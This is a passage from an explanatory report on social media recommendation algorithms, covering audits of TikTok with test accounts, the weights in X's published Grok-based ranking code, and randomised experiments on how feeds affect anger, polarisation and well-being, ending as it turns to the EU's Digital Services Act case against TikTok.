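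Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They argue that popularity alone can't explain the pattern, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics had been used a similar number of times. An outside audit can't confirm suppression, because TikTok may instead have had fewer suitable videos to recommend. The accounts' interest in cooking also meant that TikTok could easily recommend cooking videos instead.

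Four other accounts watched videos from both sides of US politics. The political videos in their feeds mostly opposed right-wing politics, and this lean grew slightly, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 means every video took that side. Some earlier audits had found a push to the right. Pecher and colleagues note that events in the United States during the test may have affected the result.

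### Accounts posing as teenagers

Audits of what TikTok recommends to children reach very different conclusions, partly because their test accounts behave differently. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) used 20 accounts registered in Italy, half as 13-year-olds and half as people just over 18. The accounts scrolled for four days without showing any particular interest. A language model classified fewer than 10% of the videos as harmful in each age group. The median was 2.3% for the younger accounts and 3.4% for the adults, but two of the younger accounts had about 14% and 25%.

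Xue and colleagues conclude that TikTok's moderation may barely distinguish between the age groups, but their measure is too rough to settle the question. The model classified videos from their descriptions alone, and when people checked a sample of 100 videos, they found that only 59% of those it had labelled harmful were harmful.

In its 2022 test, *Deadly by Design*, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) put "loseweight" in some accounts' usernames to signal a vulnerability. TikTok recommended 12 times as many self-harm and suicide videos to these accounts as to the standard accounts.

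In late 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm set up six American, British and Irish test accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. During two hours of scrolling, the accounts lingered on and liked videos about looks, exercise and building muscle, according to Faisal (2026) in the news site Paktechstan. According to the group's campaign page, *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, one in four recommended posts contained material that broke TikTok's own rules by the second hour, and recommendations of suicide and self-harm content rose 19-fold after the researchers simulated worsening anxiety about the body.

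These tests suggest what can happen to a child who lingers on such videos, while Xue and colleagues' test is closer to what a child with no stated interests might see. Neither measures how often actual 13-year-olds see such videos. The campaign page, where readers are asked to lobby Congress, includes the 19-fold rise but not the underlying counts, so the number could still be small after the rise.

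### Why audits are hard to repeat

In early 2025, a Slovak team spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier audits of TikTok. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports that some of the original code was missing or incomplete, and that the earlier papers left out details such as how long an account should watch each video. TikTok had also changed, with advertisements now making up about one in four items, and a sports event that earlier test accounts had followed was long over.

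The earlier audits found that following a creator affected the feed most, but the new one found that watching videos did. Watching a video four times had a much stronger effect than watching it once or twice. The algorithm may have changed between the audits, but the team also found flaws in the older methods. For example, some accounts had watched videos of interest for less time than irrelevant ones.

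The choice of measure could also change the results. The team compared the hashtags in the feeds of accounts in the United States and other countries. On a strict measure of overlap, the American feeds were roughly ten times as similar to one another as to most of the foreign ones. On a looser measure the gap was smaller, with similarity of 80–90% among the American feeds and about 65% between them and those foreign feeds.

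Chance also strongly affects what an account is shown. Two accounts that behaved identically had an average hashtag overlap of only about 10%, so comparing single accounts, as in *AutoLike*, can easily be misleading. Repeated runs and clones, as in the Northeastern audit, reduce this problem.

The team then asked TikTok for the data it held on the test accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but likes and follows made through the website were missing for most accounts. The audits by Baumann and colleagues and by Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so watching may have influenced the recommendations in those audits more than likes and follows did. TikTok also banned 20 of the Slovak team's accounts during or after the study.

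### From test accounts to real users

Test accounts behave far more consistently than people. They stick to one or two interests and react in the same way to every matching video, however many they have been shown. They also often watch at an unusual pace. Xue and colleagues cite a median of about 90 videos a day for real users, while Jamie and colleagues' accounts saw 40 a day on the feed and Baumann and colleagues' accounts saw about 500. At the median pace, a real user would take a little over two days to watch the 200 videos within which most feeds narrowed.

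Researchers can study typical use by asking people to donate their viewing histories. Zannettou, Ayalon and colleagues (2024) collected 9.2 million video records from 347 TikTok users this way. These users left most videos before the end, unlike many of the test accounts. Causes are harder to identify with donated histories than with test accounts, because a person's interests, moods and circumstances change along with the feed.

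The Washington Post analysed the histories of nearly 900 American users and found that mental-health content was "stickier" than many other subjects, including politics and cats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Watching one mental-health video led to more of them more easily than with those other subjects, and they were harder to get rid of. One 35-year-old user said that scrolling past them didn't seem to help. In the cooking test with cloned accounts, skipping cooking videos roughly halved their share of the feed, but about one video in six was still about cooking.

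## How X ranks posts with a model built on Grok

Unlike TikTok, X has published the values in its ranking score. On 20 January 2026, its engineers released code for the For You feed in a public repository, xai-org/x-algorithm. The first version included the form of the score but not the values. A large update in August added them, and several had changed by early December.

The company had already published its engagement formula in 2023, when it was still Twitter, and was the first major social media platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* helloai writes in *X just open sourced its algorithm* that the older system used hundreds of hand-engineered features. The new one relies mostly on a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had already released.

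### From a few thousand posts to 35

When someone opens the feed, the system gathers candidate posts from two main sources. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches everyone else's posts by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers, according to the code's README (X, 2026). One network turns the user's features and past actions into an embedding, and another does the same for each post. The system multiplies the user's list by each post's list, number by number, adds up the results and picks the posts with the highest totals.

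Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts they have blocked or muted. The ranking model, also part of Phoenix, takes the user's recent actions and the remaining candidates as input and predicts how the user will react to each post. In the August version, a few thousand candidates enter this process, 50 remain after scoring and 35 appear in the feed, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide based on an AI-assisted reading of the code. The 15 spare posts replace any that later safety checks remove.

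X's README lists 15 reactions that the model predicts. Eleven count in a post's favour:

- liking, replying, reposting, quoting and sharing
- clicking on the post or on the author's profile
- watching a video or expanding a photo
- following the author
- dwelling, which means lingering on the post

The other four count against the post: pressing "Not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. These are all explicit signals, unlike dwelling, which is implicit. The list has since grown, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code.

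### The weighted sum

Like the formula in TikTok's leaked document, X's score is a weighted sum of predictions:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the release, lists the August weights. The December weights come from an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
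|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Sending it in a private message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Pressing "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

In August, replies and quotes each had a weight of 5 and reposts a weight of 1.

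The following example uses the December weights for three of these actions and ignores all the others. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 0.10 | 0.0708 | 0.15 | 0.1062 |
| Click | 0.274 | 0.20 | 0.0548 | 0.30 | 0.0822 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | 0.001 | −0.0557 | 0.004 | −0.2229 |
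| Score, rounded | | | 0.070 | | −0.034 |

The user is 50% more likely to like or click on Post B than Post A, but Post B ranks lower because the user is also 0.3 percentage points more likely to press "Not interested" on it. If that probability fell from 0.4% to 0.2%, Post B would rank just above Post A. In practice, the system moves negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, which preserves their order and keeps those posts below every post with a positive total.

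The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that one particular viewer will take an action, and doesn't count what other people have already done. In August, people began to repeat mistakenly that one report cancels out 468 likes, because the negative weight for a report is 468 times the size of the weight for a like (234 against 0.5). Social Media Today likewise described the weights as points "per action". X added a note to the code on 14 August to explain that the weights apply to probabilities, as Antipov reports. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a large weight to have any influence. In August, a 10% chance of a like added 0.05 to a post's score, while a 0.01% chance of a report took away about 0.023.

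For the same reason, mass reports do not directly lower a post's score. Comments in X's code suggest that such reactions mainly affect recommendations to people who behave like those reacting, and that a reaction counts for ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. Coordinated reports might still have an effect through moderation or future training, which the formula doesn't cover.

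People still decide how much each predicted reaction counts when X ranks posts. X's README says its engineers have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", which may be true of how the system predicts reactions. In July 2026, for example, X boosted posts from mutuals, people who follow each other. X's Nikita Bier explained that replies had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize", as quoted in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). In the August code, the boost raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutuals. Data on clicks and replies could not have settled whether a conversation between friends should count four times as much as one between strangers.

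Between August and December, the penalty for "Not interested" grew by 29%, but the weight of a like grew by 42%. The penalty therefore fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times, while it rose from 108 times the weight of a click to 203 times. On these figures, X became more willing to give up clicks, but not likes, to lower the risk of annoying the user.

### Why the model scores each post alone

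X's ranking model gives a post the same score for a given user and history, whichever other posts are processed with it. A transformer normally lets every item in its input influence how it processes the others, so a football post's score could depend on whether the other candidates were also about football. X prevents this with a mask, a rule about which parts of the input the model may combine. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, explains that when the model scores a candidate, it can use the user's history and the candidate itself, but not the other candidates.

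According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system also stores up to 750 scored candidate posts for three minutes. If the user refreshes the feed within that time and at least 500 are still available, it reuses them without running the search or the ranking model. A like or a press of "Not interested" might therefore have no effect on those scores for up to three minutes.

The drawback of scoring posts alone is that the model can't notice repetition. Ten posts that make the same joke could all get high scores. X corrects for this after the weighted sum. If a user's candidates already include k higher-ranked posts by the same author, the published settings multiply the next one's score by

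0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k.

An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%. The system also multiplies scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A final step picks a set of posts, balancing high scores against how similar the posts are to each other. Antipov describes this as deliberately giving up some predicted engagement for variety.

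### Three systems named after Grok

Public discussion of "Grok" choosing what people see on X can refer to several different things.

| System | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, the ranking model | A user's history and candidate posts | Probabilities of reactions |
| Grox, a set of classifiers | Posts and replies | Labels and scores, such as "spam" |
| Grok, the chatbot | A user's messages | Written replies |

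In a post quoted in SQ Magazine's *X open sources feed algorithm* (2026), X's engineers wrote that Phoenix has the "same transformer architecture" as Grok. Models with the same architecture, or design, can learn different things, and Phoenix learns to predict reactions rather than to write text. The small trained version that X released in May has only two layers. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, also says the feed likely uses a specialised model rather than the Grok-1 model that xAI released.

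Grox examines the content itself. According to helloai, it labels posts as people publish them, and its tasks include detecting spam, sorting posts into categories and enforcing X's rules. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* reports that it also scores replies from 0 to 3. Labels can greatly affect who sees a post. A spam label, for instance, can remove a post from strangers' feeds while the author's followers still see it.

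In July 2026, X also began using Grok outside the feed, to find accounts that fish for engagement and exclude them from its payments to creators (Hutchinson, 2026, *X updates its engagement bait detection*). In November, X added similar labels to the feed code for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, the ranking ignores predicted replies to such a post. The classifier would then change the post's score but not the ranking model's predictions.

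The chatbot is a separate product. X's README doesn't mention conversations with it among the data that Phoenix uses to rank posts.

None of the 15 reactions in the README is an emotion. But the code includes a step that guesses the user's gender, with a confidence score, so X is willing to infer personal traits that users haven't stated. The user who reported the December weights also found an unused rule that X calls "negativity". Despite its name, the rule measures how people behave around a post, not the mood of the post or the reader. It would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they received more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual.

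### The October changes: time and finished reading

In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced two changes to the feed. One would improve its predictions of how long people will look at a post, and the other would identify posts that people read from beginning to end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented this as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X had not explained when the new models would take effect or how much weight they would have relative to the existing signals.

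Viewing time already counted towards a post's score before Musk's announcement. In August each predicted second had a weight of 0.004, so ten predicted seconds added as much to the score as an 8% chance of a like. The model may rescale its predictions first, which would change this comparison. By early December the code also included a bonus weight of 0.385 for clicking on a post and staying for at least ten seconds, and a prediction of whether someone would finish a video longer than 30 seconds, which had a weight of zero. It isn't clear whether either of these resulted from the announcement.

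Reading time could favour long, careful posts that few people bother to like, but also posts that people read to the end because they are furious. Unlike watch time alone, the four negative reactions offer some protection against promoting the posts that infuriate people, but only if an angry reader is also likely to press one of those buttons.

### What the published code leaves out

The January release contained no numerical weights, no training data, no trained model and nothing on how X ranks advertisements, although Musk had promised the advertising code. X described the published model as "representative of the model used internally", apart from some changes for scale, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The May update added the small trained model, code for placing advertisements in the feed, and Grox. The August update added the weights, the safety filters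 and the code that X uses to train and run Phoenix, with synthetic data for outsiders to experiment on.

*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists what X still withheld: the learned parameters of the full-size Phoenix model, the prompts that tell Grox what to look for, the auction that selects advertisements and the code that builds a user's action history. X also replaced several severity thresholds with the placeholder 9.99.

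Of these omissions, the action history and the full model matter most to anyone who wants to know how the feed adapts to them. Without both, outsiders can't calculate how much pressing "Not interested" will change the next set of predictions. They know that X puts a weight of −55.72 on the predicted probability of a press, but not how far one press moves that probability for similar posts. In the audits of TikTok, by contrast, the Northeastern team measured what the button did to a feed without knowing any of the weights.

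The public code also omits some of the switches that control the feed. The labels for posts that fish for replies were inactive when X added them in November. By early December, the system was looking them up for the top 200 candidate posts each time it built a feed, but the public code did not include the final switch, which determines whether the labels affect the ranking. The user who examined the release thought this switch was probably on but could not confirm it. Some settings also vary between experimental groups, so two people may get different versions of the feed.

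Outsiders also can't tell from the repository alone whether X runs the code it has published. In July 2026 Musk promised to release X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matches the live system, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported. Such a check would do more for public trust than publishing more files. X has meanwhile been testing Under the Hood, a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have restricted their posts. This is useful to authors who suspect that X is hiding their posts, but it doesn't show readers why a post appeared in their feed.

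Even a complete and accurate copy of the code would not explain the behaviour the model has learned. Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist at the Leibniz institute, argues that any political bias now lies in the trained model instead of in rules that people can read. He thinks the model has learned from users' reactions that anger keeps people on the platform, which favours populist and right-wing posts. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from the code. He also made the argument before X published the negative weights, which could work against some of those posts.

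A post's reach doesn't rise in proportion to its score. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two or four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that their reach could grow by less or more than that, depending on the user and the post. More reach also changes how people react, and their reactions then change later predictions. Researchers have to compare users with different feeds to learn how the ranking affects people, as in an experiment on nearly 5,000 X users described in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026).

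## Experiments that changed people's feeds

Researchers can test whether a feed changes how people feel by altering it for one randomly chosen group and comparing them with people whose feeds stay the same. If the groups are large enough, chance is unlikely to explain a clear difference between them. Facebook ran an early experiment of this kind in January 2012, and its publication in 2014 set off a dispute about consent.

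### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Facebook's News Feed already selected which friends' posts people saw. For one week, the company also hid some posts because of the emotional words in them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results for 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden from the feed on a given visit, depending on the user, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. For two control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

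Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. The researchers then counted these words in people's own writing. The table shows the change in their share of all the words a person wrote, in percentage points.

| Posts reduced | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

The largest change was one fewer positive word per thousand. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another.

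Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions had spread from friends' posts to the people who read them. They argued that this was more than copying, because people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. But they measured only the words people posted, and someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact, without feeling any sadder. They also argued that the effect mattered despite being small, estimating that at Facebook's size in early 2013 it would have altered hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That total doesn't show whether any one person felt noticeably worse.

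Facebook did not ask these people individually whether they wanted to take part. They had accepted the company's Data Use Policy, as everyone does when opening an account, and the researchers counted this as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers had worked or studied, decided that its ethics rules for human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In July 2014 Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US government's policy on research with human subjects. He added that its methods may not have fully met the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

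The software used in the experiment labelled the emotion in posts but did not estimate how the person reading them felt. The experiment therefore does not show that Facebook could read its users' moods, although people sometimes take it as proof of that.

### What engagement ranking selects

Ranking posts by predicted engagement may favour some emotions, even though an ordinary feed doesn't hide posts for being cheerful or sad. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which appeared in PNAS Nexus in 2025. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets in each person's personalised feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. The users then rated all the tweets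 in random order.

| Outcome | Personalised feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side in the tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

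Readers felt happier with the personalised feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since companies test their algorithms on whether people come back. The difference in anger between the personalised and chronological feeds was largest for political tweets, at 0.75 SD for anger expressed in the tweets and 0.37 SD for anger felt by readers. For political tweets, the algorithm also did worse than chronological order at giving people what they said they wanted.

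The team then simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and hostile.

The simulated feed was less partisan mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile mostly because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents made up about the same share of political tweets as before. A feed that people say they prefer could therefore reinforce what they already believe. In a variant, the team broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share from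 the reader's own side.

Nobody used these alternative feeds. The simulated feeds drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, so a company with millions of posts to choose from might do better. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They had to rate every tweet, including ones they might normally have scrolled past, and the study measured responses at a single moment rather than any lasting change.

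One reason people engage with posts they don't want may be that they reply to argue. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) investigated this by comparing the personal values of 715 American X users, such as caring for others or respect for tradition, with the values expressed in posts in late 2024. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation between people's values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15, and the mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

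Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not, and among Democrats replies and values were slightly negatively correlated. An algorithm that treats an angry reply as a sign of interest would show people more posts that anger them. Epstein and colleagues note that the code Twitter published in 2023 gave predicted replies up to 27 times the weight of predicted likes. But they did not change anyone's feed, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people, so this feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

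### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what people saw while they were using X. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in November 2025, reports on 1,256 American users who took part during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers' browser extension intercepted the For You feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored the political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about 11% of the feeds at the start.

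After three days with no changes, the extension reordered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of them, which cut their exposure by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The other participants kept their normal feeds. The table shows how each change affected people's answers on scales from 0 to 100.

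| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

In the second experiment, half the people in the altered group had about five or fewer hostile posts added a day. That is few posts for a five-point rise in anger, but the questions about emotions appeared in the feed directly after the spot where the extension had added or removed a hostile post, so they measured reactions to a post people had just read. When the researchers asked about emotions again after the experiment, they found no significant difference between the groups.

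The change in feelings towards opponents lasted at least until the next day, but Piccardi and colleagues don't know how much longer. They compare its size to about three years of growth in Americans' dislike of the other party. The estimates are imprecise, and the gain of 2.1 degrees could plausibly be as low as 0.2 or as high as 4.1. The experiment covered only Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political.

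Reducing hostile posts had no detectable effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted, although a larger experiment might have found a small effect. If that result holds up, a platform could make its feed less hostile without losing much engagement.

A larger and longer experiment found smaller effects. Over six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either left their feeds unchanged or applied one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. On average, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on well-being. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by about 20 seconds a day on X. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford says the team doesn't know why, but speculates that X had become so infuriating that a calmer feed was a relief.

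### Switching personalisation on and off

These experiments altered some of the posts in a personalised feed but did not remove personalisation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) came closer to removing it in the experiment on nearly 5,000 X users mentioned earlier, which they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. For seven weeks in the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed.

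Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 SD. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no significant effect on their views. Neither switch significantly changed people's well-being or their dislike of the other party.

The difference between switching the algorithm on and off probably comes partly from the accounts people follow. The algorithm led some new users of the feed to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning off an algorithm therefore doesn't undo its earlier influence,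 which an experiment that only turns it off can miss. However, the people switched to the algorithm and those switched away from it had originally chosen different feeds, so differences in personality could also play a part.

A chronological feed is still personal, since each user decides whom to follow. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) ran a cleaner test with an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, where users rarely follow one another. The platform replaced the personalised feed with randomly chosen posts for about two million users, while six million others kept the normal feed. As in Facebook's 2012 experiment, users had consented only through the platform's terms of service, so the study avoided the main weakness of studies with volunteers, who may not resemble other users.

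Over a month, people with random feeds spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, which in this study meant abusive political posts, mainly against India's Muslim minority. Users who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw about half as many as similar users with normal feeds, but those who had seen the fewest went from about 10 a month to 13. Personalisation had been showing the first group more of this material, and the second group less, than a random feed would.

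People also compensated for the change. They became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and those most interested in such posts spent more time on other apps. Political attitudes did not differ between the groups in a later survey, which was large enough to detect a change of about five percentage points. Kalra concludes that what people share depends mostly on their existing tastes. But a month may be too short to change those tastes, especially if years of personalised feeds helped form them.

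### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

The largest experiments on mood paid people to stop using an app altogether. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app they were studied on. Before the 2020 US election, the researchers offered a random 27% $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The rest received $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five further weeks away. Meta, which owns both apps, ran the study with outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the text.

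Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved a combined index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a typical person from ahead of 50% of people to ahead of 52.4%. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by an average of 0.27 SD, so leaving Facebook had a little over a fifth of the effect of a typical treatment. Seven earlier experiments, all much smaller, found a larger average benefit of 0.11 SD from a week or more without social media. The highest estimate, 0.47 SD, came from a study of 140 people.

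People who left Facebook used it for 37 minutes less a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram moved all of the time they saved to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. The Instagram experiment therefore compared using Instagram with using other apps, and the effect on mood may have been small because those apps affect mood in similar ways.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. People who feel unable to give up an app for $25 a week never entered it, and giving it up may matter most for them.

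### How much of the effect comes from personalisation

A person who deactivates Facebook loses the personalised feed, but also news from friends, chances to compare themselves with others and a habit that filled spare moments. The overall effect has two parts:

effect of the app = effect of the app with an unpersonalised feed + extra effect of personalisation.

Allcott and colleagues measured only the total effect of the app. To separate out the effect of personalisation, an experiment would need three groups: one with the normal app, one with an unpersonalised feed and one without the app. None of the experiments described here had all three, so nobody can say how much of the 0.060 SD comes from personalisation.

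There is evidence that an app can affect mental health without a personalised feed. Facebook spread from one American college to the next in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed. A study of that period, which Allcott and colleagues discuss, found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

Gauthier and colleagues' results give some evidence about the extra effect of personalisation, at least on X. Among long-standing users of the algorithmic feed, turning it off made almost no difference to well-being. The margin of error implied by their figures is about 0.04 SD either way, so a benefit as large as the 0.060 SD from leaving Facebook is unlikely. The result for people who switched to the algorithm is less informative because there were fewer of them. Their well-being was 0.03 SD lower, with a margin of about 0.07 SD, so the true effect could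 be zero or larger than the effect of leaving Facebook. Subtracting one study's result from the other's would be a mistake, because X in 2023 was a different product from both Facebook in 2020 and X today.

The strongest evidence about personalisation concerns its effects on attention and content. Kalra found that it keeps people on a platform for longer and changes how much abusive material each person sees, though people may have spent less time on the random feed partly because its posts were dull. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by engagement selects angrier tweets than ordering by time, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts make people momentarily angrier. Together, these findings support the idea that ranking can make people momentarily angrier by changing what they see. The experiments have not shown that this leads to lasting distress, and none tested for clinical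 harm.

### Small averages and vulnerable users

Researchers disagree about what a small average effect means. Some think large experiments have now shown that these apps do little harm to most people, while others think the apps seriously harm a minority and that this doesn't show up in the average.

An average improvement of 0.060 SD after leaving Facebook could mean that everyone gained 0.06 SD, that 6% of people gained a full SD and the rest gained nothing, or that 20% gained 0.7 SD while the other 80% lost 0.1 SD. Each participant either left Facebook or stayed, so nobody can observe how the same person would have felt otherwise.

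Researchers can instead compare groups of people. For women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group by age and sex. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but Allcott and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. For Facebook, the benefit was larger among people over 35.

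The results for people who already felt bad are mixed. An earlier Facebook experiment by some of the same researchers found that such people gained more from leaving, but the 2020 study found no significant difference between the happier and unhappier halves of its sample. Comparing halves is a weak test for effects on a small minority. If 1% of users (ten million people on a platform with a billion users) would each gain a full SD by leaving, and all of them were in the unhappier half, the average for that half would rise by only 0.02 SD, too little for even this experiment to detect reliably.

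Vulnerable people may also see feeds very different from everyone else's. In one of the TikTok audits, mental-health videos made up about 45% of the feed for test accounts that lingered on them. An experiment on ordinary users would include few people with feeds like that, and three questions about mood would be a poor way to detect rare outcomes such as self-harm.

Experiments on individuals may also miss harm to whole communities. Someone who leaves Instagram while all their friends stay may lose touch with them, which could offset some of the benefit. If everyone left together, they might gain more. Researchers could test this by assigning whole schools, rather than individual pupils, to limit their use. The spread of Facebook through American colleges was a natural experiment of roughly this kind. Its estimated effect, 0.085 standard deviations, was larger than that of leaving Facebook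 in 2020 but still modest.

A badly harmed minority could exist even when average effects are small, but anyone who claims there is one needs evidence about those people in particular. A study described in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers embrace complexity in social media and teen mental health* tried to provide some by estimating each platform's effect on each teenager separately. TikTok and YouTube came out worse than apps used mainly for talking to friends. The study was descriptive, so it couldn't show whether the apps caused the differences.

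The public debate centres on teenagers, but Allcott and colleagues enrolled only adults. In the 2026 World Happiness Report, Chapter 3 examines whether adolescents' current levels of social media use are safe ("the product safety question") and stresses that the brain is especially open to change during puberty. Chapter 2 argues that social media use does not account for the large falls in young people's well-being in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. Across 47 countries, life satisfaction was linked six times as strongly to a sense of belonging at school as to social media use.

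The two chapters could both be right, because a product can be unsafe for some teenagers even if school matters more to most of them. The comparison with school also rests on correlations. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results were biased in unpredictable directions, and some suggested a benefit where the experiment had found harm, or the reverse.

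## The European Commission's case against TikTok's feed

European regulators can act against a platform without first establishing how much harm it does on average. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, the largest services must look for risks to their users and reduce them. In 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued three sets of preliminary findings that TikTok had broken this law. They concern addictive design, the protection of children's accounts, and a For You feed that leads people into rabbit holes.

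### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (a tenth of its population), according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). TikTok has about 170 million.

Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights or elections, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must consider how the design of their recommender systems influences each risk.

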